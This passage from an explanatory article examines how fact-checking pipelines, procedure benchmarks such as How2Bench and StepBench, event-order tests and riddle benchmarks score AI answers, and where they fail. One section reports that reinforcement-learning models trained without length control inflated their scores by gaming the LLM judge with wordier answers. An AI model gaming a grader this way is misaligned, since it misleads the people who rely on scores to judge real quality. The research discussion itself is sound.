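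Pipelines from 2026 represent and verify claims differently from earlier ones, but they still filter out advice. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and complex ones part by part. Before any checking, it prompts a model to return an empty string for any sentence that consists entirely of opinion, commands, questions or transitions. If a sentence mixes opinion and fact, the model keeps the factual part.

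One of their examples is an answer about eating only vegetables for a week. It ends with recommendations, one of which is to consider a vitamin B12 supplement if the diet lacks fortified foods. Under the prompt's rule, the model should discard that sentence, even though it is one of the sentences a reader is most likely to act on.

The same answer states that too little protein and too few calories could make the body break down muscle, especially with physical activity. The search returned pages about protein and muscle, but the verifier classed them as insufficient to settle the claim. ElementCheck labels such claims "not enough evidence", but its main results group them with refuted claims, as VeriScore does. Separating the two groups is harder. On one set of sentences, ElementCheck's accuracy, with each label weighted equally, was 74% with two labels and 57% with three. Part of that drop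 is expected, since guessing would be right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) breaks each claim into a core statement and qualifiers such as a date, so that a wrong date removes only part of the credit. Its extraction prompt excludes "Pure Advice/Imperatives", along with predictions, unattributed opinions, and the model's remarks about itself. In one of the prompt's examples, an answer containing only opinions about a city plan yields an empty list, so its precision is zero divided by zero and the answer has no score.

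The prompt does keep reported opinions, because whether someone holds an opinion can be checked. It would therefore drop "Knead for ten minutes" but probably keep "Professional bakers recommend kneading for ten minutes". Two models could give the same advice and have different amounts of it checked just because they phrased it differently. Liu and colleagues found that their score closely matched human judgements on 157 biographies, but biographies rarely contain advice, so this result does not establish how well the rule works elsewhere.

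The same preference for verifiable claims has spread to training. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to list the claims for its answer, with its confidence in each, before writing the answer. In the last training stage, a correct claim earns 0.4 points and an incorrect one loses 0.6. If the list as a whole scores too low on verifiability, relevance or faithfulness to the model's reasoning, the model gets a flat penalty of −1 instead. The final answer is written from the claims that remain, so it is unlikely to include instructions. This may suit a biography, but it would be a poor way to train a model to explain how to bake bread. The method handles unsettled claims more carefully than most scoring rules do, because its training examples give such claims a confidence of about 0.5 instead of treating them as false.

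### How reliably do models separate the two?

All the pipelines that filter out advice rely on a language model to decide which text is verifiable. Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's filtering by showing three people the claims that VeriScore and SAFE had extracted from 120 texts, and asking which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They chose VeriScore's list in 93% of 360 judgements. But SAFE ran without its relevance check, to save time and money, and the question matched what VeriScore was designed to do. The result shows that VeriScore filters better than a system with no filter, but not how often it makes mistakes.

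FactBench comes closer to measuring an error rate. Two annotators examined each of 4,467 units that VERIFY had passed as verifiable, and both accepted 82.6% of them. At least one annotator rejected the other 17.4%, either because the unit was uncheckable or because it lacked context, such as the name of the person it described. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of these cases are hard for people to judge too.

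Pipelines also miss text that they should check. In a smaller test on 48 answers, VERIFY's units captured 78% of the factual content that human annotators listed. ElementCheck gave a verdict on 78% to 94% of the sentences people had marked as containing verifiable claims, depending on the model running it. This range does not measure how many uncheckable sentences also received a verdict.

Even published test sets contain many doubtful items. *Verifying the Verifiers* collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a model judge, from each statement alone, whether it was verifiable. It discarded about 42% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. Many of the discarded statements may have been checkable in their original context, so the figure reflects missing context more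 than advice or opinion.

Errors of this size matter when models' scores are close. On FactBench's hardest prompts, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all had factual precision between 73.8% and 75.7%. The errors also affect some models more than others. VERIFY captured 87% of the factual content in answers from the largest Llama model but only 72% in answers from Gemini. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that heavily formatted answers were harder for VERIFY to break into units.

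## How can anyone tell whether a procedure works?

Even a pipeline that searched the web for every instruction in an answer would pass many procedures that don't work, because steps that are each sound on their own can fail when combined.

### Sound steps that fail together

This can happen in at least four ways: a step may be missing, two steps may be in the wrong order, a quantity may be unstated, or two steps may contradict each other. The cake-flour example in the table comes from *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the other three come from *How2Everything*.

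| Fault | Goal | What the answer tells the reader to do | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Turn all-purpose flour into cake flour | Sift a cup of flour several times | Nothing replaces part of the flour with cornstarch |
| Wrong order | Make an alkyl chloride from an alcohol | Add the drying agent, then heat the mixture | The drying agent belongs at the end |
| Unstated quantity | Glaze nuts in a slow cooker | Cook on low heat until the glaze thickens | It gives no times and doesn't mention taking off the lid |
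| Contradiction | Build a wooden toy | Cut five equal pieces, then arrange them from largest to smallest | Equal pieces have no largest |

Cooks do sift flour and chemists do use drying agents, so a search could easily support these instructions one at a time.

*How2Everything* also has a legal example, where the fault is easier to miss. The goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment while following the required procedure for notifying the co-owners. The reference procedure, taken from a web page, and the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both have five steps.

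| Step | Reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare a notice of the sale conditions for all co-owners | Have a notary draft a notice of the sale for all co-owners |
| 2 | Have a notary draw up a document with the conditions | Send the notice by letter with a list of contents, and keep the receipt |
| 3 | Send the document to each co-owner by letter with a list of contents, and get receipts | Have the notary prepare the sale agreement |
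| 4 | Wait 30 days for co-owners to say whether they want to buy | Sign the agreement in front of the notary |
| 5 | Sell the share to a third party | Collect the registered document and the final receipt |

Gemini's answer leaves out the 30-day wait. Every step it includes is a plausible part of such a sale, so a fact-checking pipeline would have no false claim to catch. But a seller who followed the answer could sign the share away before the co-owners had their chance to buy it.

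The answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both included a waiting period, and the judge passed them even though neither included its length. That seems reasonable, because the goal doesn't name a country and the rules may differ between countries. Still, a seller would have to look up the number of days before acting on either answer.

A checker can notice an omission only if it has a record of what should be there. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of what gets lost when language models discuss a news story with each other, gives a judge two lists, one with all the facts from an article and the other with only some of them. The judge decides whether the shorter list would mislead a reader, which can happen when a caveat or condition is lost, even if many of the facts survive. A fact-checking pipeline can't make this comparison because it has only the shorter list.

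The pipeline loses the order of the steps even earlier, when it splits the text into claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) sets four requirements for splitting a sentence well: each claim makes one assertion, the claims together cover the sentence, every name and number is kept, and no claim repeats another. None of these concerns order, so a list of claims could meet all four with the steps in the wrong sequence.

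### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly this affects automatic evaluators, using stories instead of instructions. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, the same events suggest that she provoked the violence.

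The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 source texts, about half television transcripts and half literary works, each with a summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. An algorithm shuffled the events, and GPT-4o mini rewrote them one at a time as if they had happened in the new order. There are four false versions of each summary. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events are in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% are. Annotators read 200 of the false versions and found the events themselves intact in nearly all of them.

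Zheng and colleagues report results as AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen true summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Average AUC | AUC on the hardest versions |
|---|---|---|---|
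| FActScore | Atomic claims, one at a time | 50.45 | 49.65 |
| AlignScore | Sentences, one at a time | 56.63 | 56.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore | Atomic claims and the order of events | 65.25 | 57.87 |

FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, performed at chance. The same model did almost 14 points better when it read the whole text than when it checked claims separately.

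DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own attempt to fix this. It sorts the claims into events and descriptive facts, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and α is the share of claims that are events. S_EO, the order score, is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a summary has four events and one descriptive fact, all correct, so its factual precision is 100%, but it puts the second event last. Two of the six event pairs are then in the wrong order, so S_EO is 0.67 and the DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.73.

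DoveScore does much better than FActScore, but it beats asking GPT-4o mini about the whole text by only one point, and does slightly worse on the hardest versions. It would also suit procedures poorly. It would penalise harmless changes in order, such as chopping the onions after the carrots when either order works. It would also miss the omitted wait in the apartment sale, because it checks only the events that are present.

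These evaluators ran on older models, such as the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer tools in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*. Their benchmark, ChronoFake, has 30,706 articles built from real events on Wikipedia. About a third put the events in a false order. The rest are true, but half of those use flashbacks, so a detector can't identify the false articles just by looking for events told out of sequence.

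One real case is a political narrative in which the White House published its memorandum of a call between President Trump and Ukraine's president only after Adam Schiff had described the call in public. Both events happened, but the memorandum came out a day before Schiff spoke. Searching for evidence can make such errors of timing harder to spot. If a post office closed and later reopened, for example, a search may return a page about the wrong period that seems to support a false claim about it.

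A detector that labelled every ChronoFake article true would be right about 67% of the time. Two existing detectors that retrieve evidence scored 75% and 77%. The best existing detector scored 82% without using any evidence, which suggests that the false articles differ from the true ones in wording as well as chronology. Wang and colleagues' system, which uses GPT-5.4 mini to compare the article's timeline with one built from the evidence, scored 89%. When they trained it only on other kinds of fake news, it scored 70%, barely above the 67% from labelling every article true.

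Neither benchmark directly tests how well a leading 2026 model would spot a false order just by reading the source and the whole text. More generally, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which tests evaluators on deliberately altered answers, concludes from earlier research that no single factuality metric has yet proved robust, general and efficient.

### How2Everything's test for critical failures

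*How2Everything* looks for critical failures in a procedure instead of false claims.

How2Bench is a benchmark of 7,000 procedures taken from online tutorials. Its developers started with 980,000 tutorial pages on 14 topics, including law, cooking, health and electronics. They used GPT-4.1 to extract a goal and an ordered list of steps from each suitable page, and dropped lists with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps. They also had GPT-4.1 filter out unsuitable tasks, make the goals more specific and list the resources each procedure needs. This left 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. They used 500 from each topic for the benchmark and kept the rest for training.

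The model under test receives the goal, the list of resources and the number of steps. It writes exactly that many steps, each a short sentence with one main action. An LLM judge then compares them with the reference procedure from the web page and lists any critical failures. A critical failure is an omission, extra action, contradiction, case of severe vagueness or other departure from the reference that is serious enough to prevent the goal from being achieved or make the instructions unusable. For example, if the task is to decorate a terracotta pot as a gift, writing a different message on the card isn't a critical failure.

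The score is the share of procedures with no critical failure:

Score(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[J(g, R, S*, S) = no failure]

The sum runs over D, the set of tasks. For each task, g is the goal, R the resources, S* the reference procedure and S the model's procedure. J is the judge's verdict, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the judge found no failure and 0 if it found any. A single critical failure is therefore enough for a procedure to score 0, as the recipe for a loaf with 100 g of salt would.

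### Agreement about what is critical

People find it hard to agree on which faults are critical. In *How2Everything*'s pilot studies, some annotators flagged every difference from the reference, while others missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The developers improved the training materials, gave annotators a qualification test and chose the three who best understood the task. On 200 procedures that needed no specialist knowledge, alpha rose to 0.593 for whether a procedure contained any critical failure, and was 0.307 for where the first failure occurred. Some of the improvement probably came from selecting the annotators, so untrained readers would likely agree less.

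GPT-5 matched the majority of the three annotators on 83.0% of the 200 cases. How2Judge, a small open model that the developers trained on about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts, matched the majority on 80.5%. Individual annotators agreed with the others 85% to 89% of the time, only slightly more often than the models agreed with the majority. GPT-5 can mark all 7,000 procedures for about $15, while the annotators cost $3,600.

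An error rate of one in five is tolerable when comparing models across thousands of procedures, but too high for telling one person whether a set of instructions will work. Nobody in this comparison carried out a procedure. The annotators, like the judge, read the model's steps beside the reference, so the 83% measures how often they agreed, not how often they were right about what would happen if someone followed the steps.

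### Scores, and how to inflate them

GPT-5 scored 68.0% on How2Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%, and Qwen3 32B, an open model, 46.0%. Newer models have since replaced the leaders. All four models did worse on longer procedures. Each extra step cut GPT-5's odds of passing by about 15%, and those of the smaller Qwen3 8B by about 26%.

These figures don't mean that 68% of GPT-5's procedures work. The judge counts refusals as failures, and it recorded three critical failures when GPT-5 declined to give instructions for a molecular biology task. The choice of judge also changes the scores. How2Judge passed 30% of the procedures written by Qwen3 4B, while GPT-5 passed 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 16%. The leading models ranked in the same order under all four judges that the developers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

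*How2Everything* also used the score for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many procedures and earns a reward for each one that passes. The model earned a second reward for keeping its answers close to the reference in length. Without this second reward, the answers grew longer and the scores rose much further.

| Model | Before training | After, with length control | After, without length control | Length without control, relative to the reference |
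|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 1.34 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 1.53 times |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3% | 37.9% | Not run | Not run |

Without length control, an 8-billion-parameter model almost equalled GPT-5. Some of the extra text may have improved the procedures, since missing times and temperatures are common failures. But the developers had already found that making a procedure wordier could raise its score, even when they tried to add no information. They therefore treat most of this rise as gaming the judge.

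The gains with length control are more believable. They persisted, at 7 to 11 points, when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same answers. But both models also compared the answers with web references, so they would probably miss many of the same errors.

### Limits of a web reference

The judge's instructions describe the reference procedure as guaranteed to achieve the goal and call for as little outside knowledge as possible. The developers acknowledge that some references contain errors. When they had GPT-4.1 check the references, it accepted 96.6%, but this was not an independent check because GPT-4.1 had also extracted and filtered the procedures.

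Some references can't be right or wrong in the ordinary sense. One, for example, explains how to analyse an astrological birth chart. A model can pass by reproducing the essential steps, but no one could establish that the procedure works.

The judge may also fail a good alternative to the reference procedure. In one of the examples written to teach the judge, the reference recipe for red lentil dhal calls for soaking the lentils for eight hours and steaming them in an oven. The model's version calls for soaking them for 30 minutes and simmering them on the stove. The example labels both differences critical. The second label is fair because the goal specified an oven, but red lentils simmer well with little or no soaking, so the dish would probably have been fine.

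Giving the model the number of steps makes answers easier to compare, but real users don't do this. The number may help a model by hinting at how much detail the task needs, or hurt it by leaving no room for a step. Gemini's fifth step in the apartment sale was to collect the final paperwork. With a sixth, it might have included the wait. The resource list is another hint that users wouldn't normally give.

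The filters also remove some of the most practical questions. *How2Everything* excludes tasks that involve clicking through a website or app, because menus change and the judge can't see the screen. It excludes procedures tied to a particular product or organisation for similar reasons, and creative goals because success depends on taste. How2Bench scores therefore don't cover questions such as how to change a phone setting or write a wedding speech.

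### Finding the missing or misplaced step

For *StepBench*, Rahmani and colleagues collected 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, including software tasks such as blurring the background in a Zoom call. They used *How2Everything*'s definition of a critical failure, and their own small judge model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of 200 plans.

They also turned each procedure into questions with fixed answers, so no judge was needed. The model has to choose a missing step from four options, find a step that belongs to another procedure, or put shuffled steps back in order. These tests separate kinds of error that a single pass-or-fail grade would combine.

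| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a whole procedure with no critical failure | 92.1% | 84.5% | 53.6% |
| Choosing the missing step | 73.6% | 78.2% | 26.3% |
| Finding the wrong step | 66.5% | 71.1% | 48.0% |
| Restoring the exact order | 63.0% | 58.7% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote sound procedures far more often than its scores for restoring the order of steps would suggest. Its ordering accuracy fell from 87% for two-step procedures to 33% for those with nine or more steps. Part of the explanation is that the ordering test accepts only the reference order, even when some steps could be swapped harmlessly. The references are also imperfect. GPT-4.1 removed steps it considered unnecessary and rearranged others, and a majority of annotators approved only 81.5% of the resulting procedures in a sample.

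Across the 14 model configurations tested, scores for putting steps back in order correlated at 0.96 with scores for writing sound procedures. Rahmani and colleagues suggest using the fixed-answer tests as a quick indicator of how well a model writes procedures. The tests may well work for ranking models, but the configurations ranged from a 4-billion-parameter model to a frontier one, and stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. The correlation doesn't show that a model able to order the steps of a particular task will also write a sound procedure for it.

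For 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, the average share of whole procedures without a critical failure was 16 points lower than for older ones, after adjusting for topic and length. Scores for choosing missing steps and finding wrong ones hardly changed. The models may have memorised some of the older articles, or the newer procedures may be harder to write from the title alone.

Experts co-wrote 96% of the wikiHow articles in the main set, which should make them more reliable than an average web page. But wikiHow's staff had tried the instructions in only 59 of the 2,920 articles.

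### Running the steps, or having people follow them

Trying a procedure out can reveal faults that neither the judge nor the reference would. It also means that an unusual method gets credit if it works. How practical this is depends on what the procedure acts on.

| Method | What decides the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running code or commands | The computer's output | Works only for tasks on a computer, and tests may miss some errors |
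| Simulation | The final state of a simulated world | The simulator covers only the objects and effects that someone programmed |
| Trial with people | What the participants achieve | Slow and expensive, and people make their own mistakes |

Computer tasks are the easiest to try out. One *StepBench* question asks how to check how long a Linux computer has been running. The reference uses the command "uptime -p", while Llama 3.1 8B left out the "-p". The judge correctly treated this as only a difference in output format, but running the command would have shown that in a second, without a reference. *How2Everything* excludes tasks like this, although they are among the few that a benchmark could check by running them.

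Graders normally mark programming answers by running the program on test inputs and comparing the output with the expected results. *How2Everything* used three such benchmarks to see whether training on procedures had damaged other abilities. Scores on one of them, HumanEval+, rose by 3.5 points for Qwen3 4B and fell by 1.7 for Qwen3 8B and 1.0 for Olmo. The other two showed no consistent improvement either. The only gains of ten points or more were on the test marked by the judge, where nothing was executed. The coding results don't refute those gains, because writing code is a different skill from explaining how to glaze nuts.

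Some physical tasks can be tested in simulation. Rahmani and colleagues describe Embodied Agent Interface (2024), which runs a model's plan in a simulated household and uses the result to label steps as missing, unnecessary or out of order. ACPBench (2025) describes 13 kinds of planning problem in a formal language that specifies what each action requires and changes, so a program can work out whether a plan is valid. Both can identify the kinds of faults that claim-by-claim checking misses. But a household simulator won't show that a loaf is inedible unless someone has programmed it to model the effect of salt on bread, and neither method can represent the co-owners of an apartment.

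Trials with people can cover almost any procedure, and they test more than the text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five hands-on tasks, randomly assigned to use either leading language models or only the internet. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and trained them only in laboratory safety. Participants had to find the right steps, understand them, operate unfamiliar equipment and keep their samples free of contamination. A correct written procedure could therefore fail because it assumed a skill that a beginner lacked.

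Tests on a computer leave out that last part. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models on written questions and coding tasks in biology. Access raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement, which is probably a ratio of odds, since 17 is about 3.4 times 5. This is good evidence that the models helped people produce correct answers, but it can't show whether the same people could have done the work in a laboratory.

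The hands-on trial compares two sources of help, so a failed task doesn't show whether the model's instructions were wrong or the participant made a mistake. To find out which, researchers would need to record the instructions and have a skilled person follow them too. The trial also took eight weeks to cover five tasks, so no one could mark 7,000 procedures this way.

A cheaper study could have people carry out a few hundred everyday procedures that an LLM judge had already marked, including some it had marked as failing. Comparing the marks with the results would show how often the judge was wrong about whether a procedure works, which agreement between readers cannot show.

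## Why does looking up evidence fail on riddles and reasoning questions?

A checker can test a recipe by cooking it, but there is nothing to try out with a riddle or a reasoning question. Usually no page contains the answer either, because it has to be worked out by thinking about the question. A search often returns relevant pages anyway, but they fail to settle the answer for different reasons.

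### What a search returns

| Kind of question | Example | Answer | Likely search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with stated constraints | Ana, Ben and Cleo own a cat, a dog and a parrot. Ana owns the parrot, and the dog isn't Ben's. Who owns the cat? | Ben | Similar puzzles with other clues |
| Lateral-thinking riddle | A cowboy arrives on Friday, stays two days and leaves on Wednesday. How? | His horse is called Wednesday | The riddle and its usual answer |
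| Trick question | My car needs a wash, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Do I walk or drive? | Drive, because the car has to be there | Advice about short journeys, and pages about this question |
| False premise | In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won only two | Pages about her prizes of 1903 and 1911 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo exist only in the puzzle, so no page could support the claim that Ben owns the cat. Pages about similar puzzles can even mislead, because their details differ. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw this with much harder questions in *TheoPhysEval*, where they gave AI agents (models that can use tools) 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Experts often created these by changing the details of a published problem. One question moved a calculation about a kind of black hole from five dimensions to four. With web search on,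 Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas without adapting them. With it off, they made a different mistake. On another question, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question gave different data. It didn't do this with web search off.

Search made little difference overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with search and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Chandra and colleagues think this is because the models have memorised much of the physics literature, so the result doesn't mean that published work is unhelpful. But a model still had to do the new calculation itself.

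A search would probably find the expected answer to the cowboy riddle, but other answers can also work. For example, the cowboy could have left on Sunday, come back on Tuesday and left again on Wednesday. A small change in wording can also make the expected answer wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cowboy who arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. Friday to Monday is three days, so there is nothing more to explain, but a search would likely return the original riddle, whose answer depends on the horse's name.

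The car-wash question depends on a fact so obvious that few people would write it down. People do write things that support the wrong answer, such as that driving very short distances wastes fuel. The question spread on social media in February 2026, so a search would now find pages that discuss it, but they wouldn't cover every new version. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), for example, asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired.

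Looking up evidence comes closest to working on questions with a false premise. If a question asks when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, a list of her prizes is enough to refute an answer such as "1921". But a fact-checking pipeline checks only the claims in the answer, so it can miss a false assumption in the question. If someone asks why Curie's third Nobel Prize was controversial, a model could describe the newspaper attacks on her private life in 1911, the year she won her second. Every statement might be true, and the answer would score 100% for factual precision, but the reader would still believe she won a third prize.

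### Checking the answer and checking the reasoning

A grader can check the final answer, the reasoning that led to it, or both. Either can be correct when the other is wrong.

Suppose a model solves the pet puzzle like this: "Ana owns the dog. Cleo must therefore own the parrot, which leaves the cat for Ben." Ben is the right answer, but both statements before it are false. A grader that compared only the final answer with the gold answer would give the model full marks.

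Suppose a model answers the car-wash question: "The car wash is 50 metres away. Walking there takes about a minute. Driving would use fuel. You should walk." The first three statements are true, but the conclusion is wrong. Many pipelines would discard the last sentence as advice and give the answer a perfect score. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes similar real answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, with numbered reasons for walking.

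The final answer is enough if someone only wants the name of the cat's owner, but the reasoning matters more when people use a score to predict how a model will do on other questions. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test a model's reasoning without reading it. They report that all four chatbots in the original car-wash post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models were right every time in a follow-up test by the company Opper AI. A model that recommends driving may just favour driving, without having thought about the car, so they also asked about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, which does not require the car.

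Their CORE-100 test has 100 pairs of this kind. In one version of each pair an unstated constraint applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. The model chooses between two actions, seven times for each version. Its selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often it chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the constraint is gone. A model that always recommended driving would score 1 − 1 = 0.

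| Respondent | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the trick questions alone but ranked only fourth of the ten models on selectivity. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose the questions. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but the original weakness remained in mid-2026. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

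LLM judges can make the same mistake as the models they grade. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a grading note that described the hidden constraint, then had it grade answers to versions of the questions without that constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the note gave only the question and the correct answer, it graded all 480 responses in the test correctly.

### Scores on riddles and trick questions

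*BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of lateral thinking built from 373 puzzles on public websites. Each puzzle has two variants, one reworded and one with a new setting, for example a story about a pilot whose aeroplane is called Tuesday. A model that had only memorised the original should fail the variant with the new setting. All the questions are multiple-choice, partly because a riddle can have several correct explanations.

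ChatGPT, the strongest model tested, got 63% of the sentence puzzles right, against 92% for people. It got all three versions of a puzzle right only 40% of the time, against 89% for people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice lets a model pick the right option for the wrong reason. In a small trial without options, people averaged 2.64 out of 5 and models 2.62, so the large human lead depended on the multiple-choice format.

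Models have since nearly closed the gap on a similar test. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. The top model listed there, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%, and people averaged 83.7%. Only nine people took the test, and they answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, so a gap of less than two points doesn't show that people are still ahead.

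Tang's 100 brainteasers are grouped by type of trick. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% overall and 100% on questions with embedded false premises. Questions with a hidden physical constraint, like the one about the boat, were among the hardest, and the eight models averaged 40% on them. However, each type has only five questions, and Tang had no formal human baseline.

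In the most recent study, *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles they already know the answers to. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of a sample of 255 without tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, at 84% to 86%. Seventeen puzzles went unsolved by all nine models, but only three of those were riddles. Many of the others hid information in the way they were presented.

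High scores on riddles may partly reflect memory. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, as with the cowboy who leaves on Monday.

| | Genuine riddles | Versions without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When given the first 40% of each genuine riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they could complete this way, and less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles. This is good evidence that memory interferes with solving altered riddles, but all nine models ran without extended thinking, which may have lowered their scores. On 149 puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how familiar puzzles mislead models, thinking mode raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 30% to 60%.

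### Checking steps with other tools

Developers have tried to extend fact-checking to reasoning by replacing the search engine. *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) kept the usual pipeline but changed what counts as a claim and where the evidence comes from to suit the task.

| Task | What counts as a claim | How FacTool checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | A short statement of fact | Searches Google |
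| Mathematics | One arithmetic operation | Runs the operation in Python |
| Programming | A piece of code | Runs it on test inputs and compares the output with the majority result from other solutions |
| Literature review | A cited paper's title, year and authors | Looks it up on Google Scholar |

These tools can catch errors that a web search can't, but they miss others. Suppose a coat costs £60 after a 25% discount, and someone asks what it cost before. A model might reason that 25% of 60 is 15, and that 60 + 15 = 75. Both calculations are correct, so FacTool's arithmetic check would pass them, but the answer is wrong because the discount was 25% of the original price, £80, not of £60. The programming check has a similar weakness. A model writes the other solutions, and if it misreads the task in the same way in most of them, the majority result will be wrong.

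Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built *FELM* to test fact-checking systems. They collected models' answers on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and labelled the errors piece by piece. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses 710 problems from *FELM*, including 207 on reasoning and 194 on mathematics. It links each claim in an answer to the claims it depends on, and uses a claim's position in this network to help judge how far to trust it. The *Factcheck-Bench* pipeline has no such step.

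FELM's answers are short, averaging four claims and about three links each, and 62% contain no errors. Longer arguments are harder to check, partly because a missing step leaves nothing to label. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models derive results in theoretical physics, found that failures came from missing arguments as well as faulty algebra. It also cautions that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid.

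### Solvers and proof checkers

Some other kinds of verification can work on reasoning questions where retrieval fails. A constraint solver, a program that looks for arrangements consistent with a set of rules, could settle the pet puzzle without outside evidence. If each person owns one animal, there are six possible arrangements. Only two of them give Ana the parrot, and only one of those two gives the dog to someone other than Ben.

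*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) uses 20 kinds of puzzle with fixed rules, so a program can flag a broken rule even in a half-finished solution. A legal move can still be a mistake if it makes the puzzle impossible to finish. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of these puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from about November 2025.

In mathematics, a computer can check the reasoning behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Chandra and colleagues mention two important open problems that AI agents have solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that they can, along with a formal version. The other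 is a conjecture about percolation, the study of how random links join up into large clusters, and its proof has a Lean version. No search could have confirmed either result beforehand, because nobody had proved it.

But solvers and proof checkers work on a formal version of a question, which someone has to write. The clues in the pet puzzle don't include the rule that each person owns exactly one animal. If one person could own several, six arrangements would fit the clues, and any of the three people might own the cat. Writing the formal version causes little trouble for a well-known mathematical problem, because mathematicians can compare it with the standard definitions without reading the proof. For the car-wash question, writing it is almost the whole problem, because nothing is left to work out once someone has written down the rule that the car must be at the car wash.

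Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 works relevant to using formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to turn a claim in ordinary words into a checkable one. Existing pipelines rewrite claims so that they make sense alone, but this doesn't specify details such as the period, population or measure. Until pipelines can specify those details reliably, a solver can correctly answer a slightly different question from the one intended.

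### When the gold answer is wrong

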